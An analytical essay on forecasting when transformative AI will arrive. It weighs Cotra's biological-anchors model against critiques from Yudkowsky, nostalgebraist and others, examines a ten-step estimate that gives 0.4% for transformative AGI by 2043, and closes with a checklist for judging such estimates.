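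Alexander suggests that if Cotra had used distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified growth as a crucial input. The distributions would have had to be wide enough, though. The fastest halving time Cotra used for the compute needed was two years, while algorithms that become three times as efficient each year halve it every seven and a half months.

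## Where do these estimates mislead?

Trying different inputs doesn't test whether the formula that combines them is sound. Critics object to the comparison with brains, to how much the estimates depend on one or two assumptions, and to the long chains of guesses. Some also doubt that any amount of compute would be enough to produce AGI.

### Watts and computations

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues against biological anchors in an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters. His central example is that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive as soon as computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they turn food into energy.

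In 1988, Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and expected AGI around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in time, but nobody had built AGI by then. Cotra could answer that Moravec left out training, but Yudkowsky thinks that predicting the date from training compute repeats Moravec's mistake with a different quantity. He argues that the date depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute AGI takes at each level of knowledge, of which forecasters can plot only the first.

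He also expects developers to find a cheaper method long before they can afford to train a brain-sized network. The field had already changed that much since 2007, when the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 models because nobody had a standard way to improve a single model by giving it far more compute.

Karnofsky replied that he would also be interested in a forecast based on energy if AI systems improved steadily as they used more power and showed insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and if there were no better measure. He thinks computation comes close to meeting similar conditions. He added that Cotra never assumed developers would use her method, so the possibility of a more efficient one is a reason to treat her estimate as an upper bound.

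One reader objected that evolution and human researchers search for designs so differently that the effort evolution needed is a poor guide to the effort researchers will need. Another reader replied that the two searches are related, because AI researchers study the brain and borrow from it.

The upper bound holds only if the expensive method would work, and the disagreement about that matters more than the one about watts. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, guessing that a brain-sized GPT-style network would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to such a network probably would succeed, given decades of further work on methods and environments.

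Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents also pointed out an inconsistency in his position. If the anchors carry no information, nobody can know that they are too high. He conceded the point and replied that the anchors tell us very little, but that he has other reasons for thinking Cotra's dates are too late.

So far, Yudkowsky's guess about scaling looks mostly wrong. The best models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, and they are still large neural networks trained by gradual adjustment. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no change of method as large as the one he seemed to predict, and treats the reasoning models of 2024 as a smaller step. But his guess was about the training methods of 2021, and by OpenAI's measure, GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than GPT-4's. Much of the progress between the two models came from adding RL.

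Yudkowsky named mixture-of-experts models as a technique that could make Cotra's calculation obsolete, though he doubted they would prove useful. DeepSeek and other developers now use this design for their main models, and forecasters simply count the savings as algorithmic progress.

Scott Alexander still gives Yudkowsky credit for expecting earlier dates. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would replace it, and Alexander thinks it is paying off quickly. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky again called the biological estimates absurd. Commenters replied that nobody has refuted Cotra's forecast, since AGI has not arrived, and one of them still expected transformative AI by her definition around 2045.

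The watt argument is a good reason not to use the brain as a central estimate, but it does not show that the brain figure is worthless, because researchers have measured how a network's performance improves with compute.

### Old algorithms with more compute

Cotra's medians are estimates of how much compute would be enough to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. They rest on the assumption that those algorithms could produce it if given enough compute. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to the past. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. The algorithms of 2006 should then have been able to match any AI of 2021 by using about 50 times as much compute. He finds this absurd, since in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train deep networks.

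*Biological Anchors* collects several replies. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm has a range of compute beyond which adding more helps very little, and that new algorithms mostly extend this range. Computer chess fits this pattern. Paul Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with a modern program. Modern software would have let the winner use about 50 times less compute, and modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by well over a factor of 1,000. But almost no amount of extra hardware would bring the old software up to the standard of 2015.

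A 50-fold reduction in compute over 20 years means halving it every three and a half years, the slowest rate Cotra assumed. The chess results therefore fit her assumptions for a level of play that programs had already reached in 1995, but no single rate describes the gain for a level they had not reached.

Nobody has reached AGI, so a requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020 may describe something impossible. Those algorithms might have stopped improving before reaching that level. This is the most convincing part of Yudkowsky's critique. The forecast can still give a useful date if researchers keep finding new algorithms as the old ones reach their limits. Carl Shulman, another commenter, expected this, because more compute lets researchers run more experiments and makes new kinds of algorithm worth using. He thought growth in compute also drives much of the progress in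 software.

### When one assumption does the work

nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report depends on chips getting cheaper for decades. If they do, developers will eventually be able to afford almost any method, even a rerun of evolution. Her model gives a 78% chance that enough compute will be available by 2100. If prices never fall below their 2020 level, the chance is only 34%.

A rough calculation shows why the difference is so large. On Cotra's assumptions, spending on the largest training run reaches about $1 trillion by 2100, which buys 10^29 FLOP at 2020 prices. A thousandfold gain from algorithms makes that equivalent to 10^32 FLOP, still 300 times less than the median requirement for the medium-horizon case.

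A defender of the report thought this dependence was large but not suspicious. If computing becomes about 860 times cheaper, or three orders of magnitude, the chance rises from 34% to 52%. The further three or four orders of magnitude that Cotra assumes raise it to 78%. A forecast that spreads its probability over 20 orders of magnitude should respond in roughly this way.

Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth first, and that Cotra's model is useful once we grant them. The comparison is too generous, because a meteor is very unlikely and has no place in the model, while the fall in prices is an input whose value Cotra had to choose. But Alexander is right that the price assumption matters less for early dates. In Cotra's forecast, cheaper chips supply about a third of the yearly growth in effective compute after 2025. If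 algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that share falls to a sixth.

nostalgebraist's broader complaint was that an elaborate model can depend on one or two inputs that its author has barely studied. As an aside, he mentioned algorithmic progress, which Cotra had based mainly on a single paper. It turned out to be her most damaging error. His general point survived because it did not depend on which input was the weak one.

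Cotra also limited how much algorithms could improve over the whole century, to a factor of 100 for the short-horizon hypothesis and 1,000 for the medium-horizon one, so correcting the rate alone would not have fixed the estimates. At a threefold improvement per year, algorithms had passed the first limit and nearly reached the second by 2026.

Growth in compute also explains why four of Cotra's six hypotheses gave dates within 20 years of 2050 despite starting from very different facts, which worried Alexander in 2022. In her forecast, the effective compute of the largest training run grows from 10^27 FLOP in 2025 to 10^35 in 2050. Any requirement between those amounts gets a date between those years, and the medians for the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon hypotheses all lie in that range. The similar dates are therefore no evidence that the hypotheses are right.

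Yudkowsky's less innocent explanation was that, with so many loose inputs, a forecaster can unknowingly steer toward a reasonable-sounding date. He cited Platt's law, Charles Platt's observation that AI forecasts always put AGI 30 years away, and Cotra's median was 32 years away. The evidence for the law is mixed. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts and found that it matched the law poorly, though it came closer once he removed all predictions later than 2100.

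The choice of inputs can produce a wide range of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project recalls setting each of Cotra's inputs to the value he believed and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that his intuition came first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

Changing several assumptions at once can hide how much each one matters. In a trial in 2022, Alexander gave more weight to the lifetime hypothesis and none to the genome, cut the limit on spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, slowed both economic growth and the fall in chip prices, and assumed faster progress in algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he remarked that the changes did little. But some of them bring the date forward and others push it back, so their effects partly cancel.

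### Ten steps to 0.4%

Errors in Cotra's formula can partly cancel, because she multiplies quantities that may each be too high or too low. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies probabilities, so each added step can only lower the result. The essay was written for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges gave AGI by 2043 a chance of about 10% to 45%. It counts AGI as transformative only if AI can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and companies are already using it on a large scale.

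| Step, assuming the earlier ones succeed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
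| Warnings or delays that AI itself causes do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The five technical steps alone multiply to 1.1%, and the five possible derailments reduce that by a factor of less than three.

The lowest probability concerns the compute for running AGI, not for training it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, and they give an 80% chance that AGI will need compute within four orders of magnitude of that. They estimate that current hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain and expect it to improve by at most about two orders of magnitude in 15 years. AGI would then have to run on less than a thousandth of the brain's computation. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on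 a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is 17%, almost exactly their figure.

H100 rental prices give a similar gap. Reaching 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s takes 750,000 chips running at 40% of top speed. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs $1.5 million an hour, nearly five orders of magnitude above $25.

However, their figure for the brain is a thousand to ten thousand times higher than the top of Carlsmith's main range, 10^17 FLOP/s. At his central value of 10^15, two or three H100s would provide enough compute, for about $5 an hour. Putting that value into the same bell curve raises the probability of the step from 16% to about 80%, and even 10^17 raises it to about 60%.

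This correction raises the final probability only to 2%. Treating both the running cost and the supply of chips as certain raises it to 5.4%. The estimate is therefore low mostly because it multiplies ten probabilities, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit is almost bound to give a low result. The ten steps would have to average 93% for the final probability to reach 50%.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct, even if the steps are not independent, as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. People find such probabilities hard to judge. Suppose that AI research goes either fast or slowly, with equal chances, and that each of five steps has a 90% chance of success in the fast case and 10% in the slow one. All five steps then succeed 30% of the time, nearly always in the fast case. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying those chances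 gives only 3%. The right probabilities to multiply rise from 50% for the first step to 82% for the second and 89% for the third.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for earlier successes. For instance, they assume that a world close to AGI builds chip factories much faster than we do today, but also runs a higher risk of war. Their technical probabilities still do not rise from earlier steps to later ones. This doesn't prove a mistake, since the steps differ in difficulty, but 60% seems low for robots in a world that already has fast-learning AGI at $25 an hour to help design them.

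Developers can also get around some of the steps. A model does not need to learn faster than a person if thousands of copies can practise at once and a developer can copy the result. Software can also lower the running cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. That rate would close a 1,000-fold gap in three to four years, but Epoch AI measured it on tasks that models could already do.

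Yudkowsky uses the term "Multiple Stage Fallacy" for reaching a low probability through many stages. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he applies it to another chain of stages, Carlsmith's estimate of a roughly 5% risk from power-seeking AI. The term also applies, at least in part, to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate. Their list of stages is valuable because it includes robots, factories, regulation and war, which Cotra's formula leaves out and which could all delay an economic transformation after a successful training run. But their answer of 0.4% requires more confidence in ten judgements than the evidence supports.

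### When compute is not enough

In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will build spaceships. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist assumes that ships will too once they are as large as the Moon. Ships were doubling in length about every 18 years, and extending that trend gives 2052, the same year as Cotra's median, because Alexander chose his numbers to get this result. The scientist's mistake is to extrapolate size when people lacked the knowledge to build a rocket.

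The standard reply is that compute can replace knowledge. A computer could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible game, and better algorithms only reduce the compute needed to play well. Cotra's term for algorithmic progress covers this reduction. Alexander's scientist similarly argues that passengers could always reach space by climbing a long enough ship stood on its end.

Both defences show that a method exists in principle, but not what it would cost. Researchers have measured the trade-off between compute and knowledge for predicting text and for tasks that a program can check, so it is a sound basis for forecasts there. They have not measured it for running a company or choosing a research programme.

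The data and rewards needed for training can also be missing. Cotra's formula can represent slow feedback with a large H, but it can't represent feedback that doesn't exist. She expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, around 2025, because developers would need time to collect data, test systems and meet regulations. She expected it to understate the chance for dates as late as 2075, because someone would probably have found an entirely different method by then.

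These models also mislead by comparing available compute with a single requirement, as if AI went from inadequate to transformative in one step. Real systems are uneven, and do far better at software than at using a computer by sight. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that cheap but uneven AGI could arrive well before AI that meets their definition, but a forecast with one threshold gives no date for it.

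Time horizons can give the impression that all abilities lie on one scale. Cotra's horizon is about the wait for feedback in training, which is different from what METR measures. Alexander confuses the two in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* when he argues that the hypothesis with a horizon of seconds is ruled out because AI has passed tasks lasting seconds and is now close to a day. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa, a main author of METR's study, stresses that a time horizon is not how long a model can work on its own.

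Davidson addresses the threshold problem with a gradual range, from 10^32 effective FLOP for a fifth of cognitive tasks to 10^36 for all of them. This is a clear improvement because it accounts for AI affecting the economy before it can do every task.

Davidson places every task on a single scale of compute. But the same amount of compute can produce very different abilities, depending on what developers choose to train on. For example, RL made OpenAI's o3 far more capable than GPT-4o, with almost the same pretraining loss. Some tasks may also need something other than compute. Suppose that 30% of the economy's tasks lack any reward that a developer can use in training. Davidson's scale puts these tasks last and assumes that enough compute will automate them. But AI might stall at 70% until someone finds another way to train for the rest. His range therefore describes progress well only where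 compute is the main obstacle.

### A checklist for reading an estimate

1. Does the figure cover training a model, running it, or a whole research programme? Does AGI include physical work?
2. Is it a central guess or an upper bound? If it is a bound, has anyone tested whether the method keeps improving as compute grows?
3. Which input would move the date most if it were wrong, and how closely did the forecaster study it?
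4. Which inputs are single numbers, and does the model limit how far prices or algorithms can improve?
5. If several methods agree on a date, do they share the same assumptions about growth?
6. If the estimate multiplies probabilities, would each still seem right to someone who knew that every earlier step had succeeded? Is there a way round any of the steps?
7. Besides compute, which data, environments and rewards would training need, and do they exist?
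8. What would the same method have predicted ten years earlier?
9. What could happen in the next two years that would count against it?
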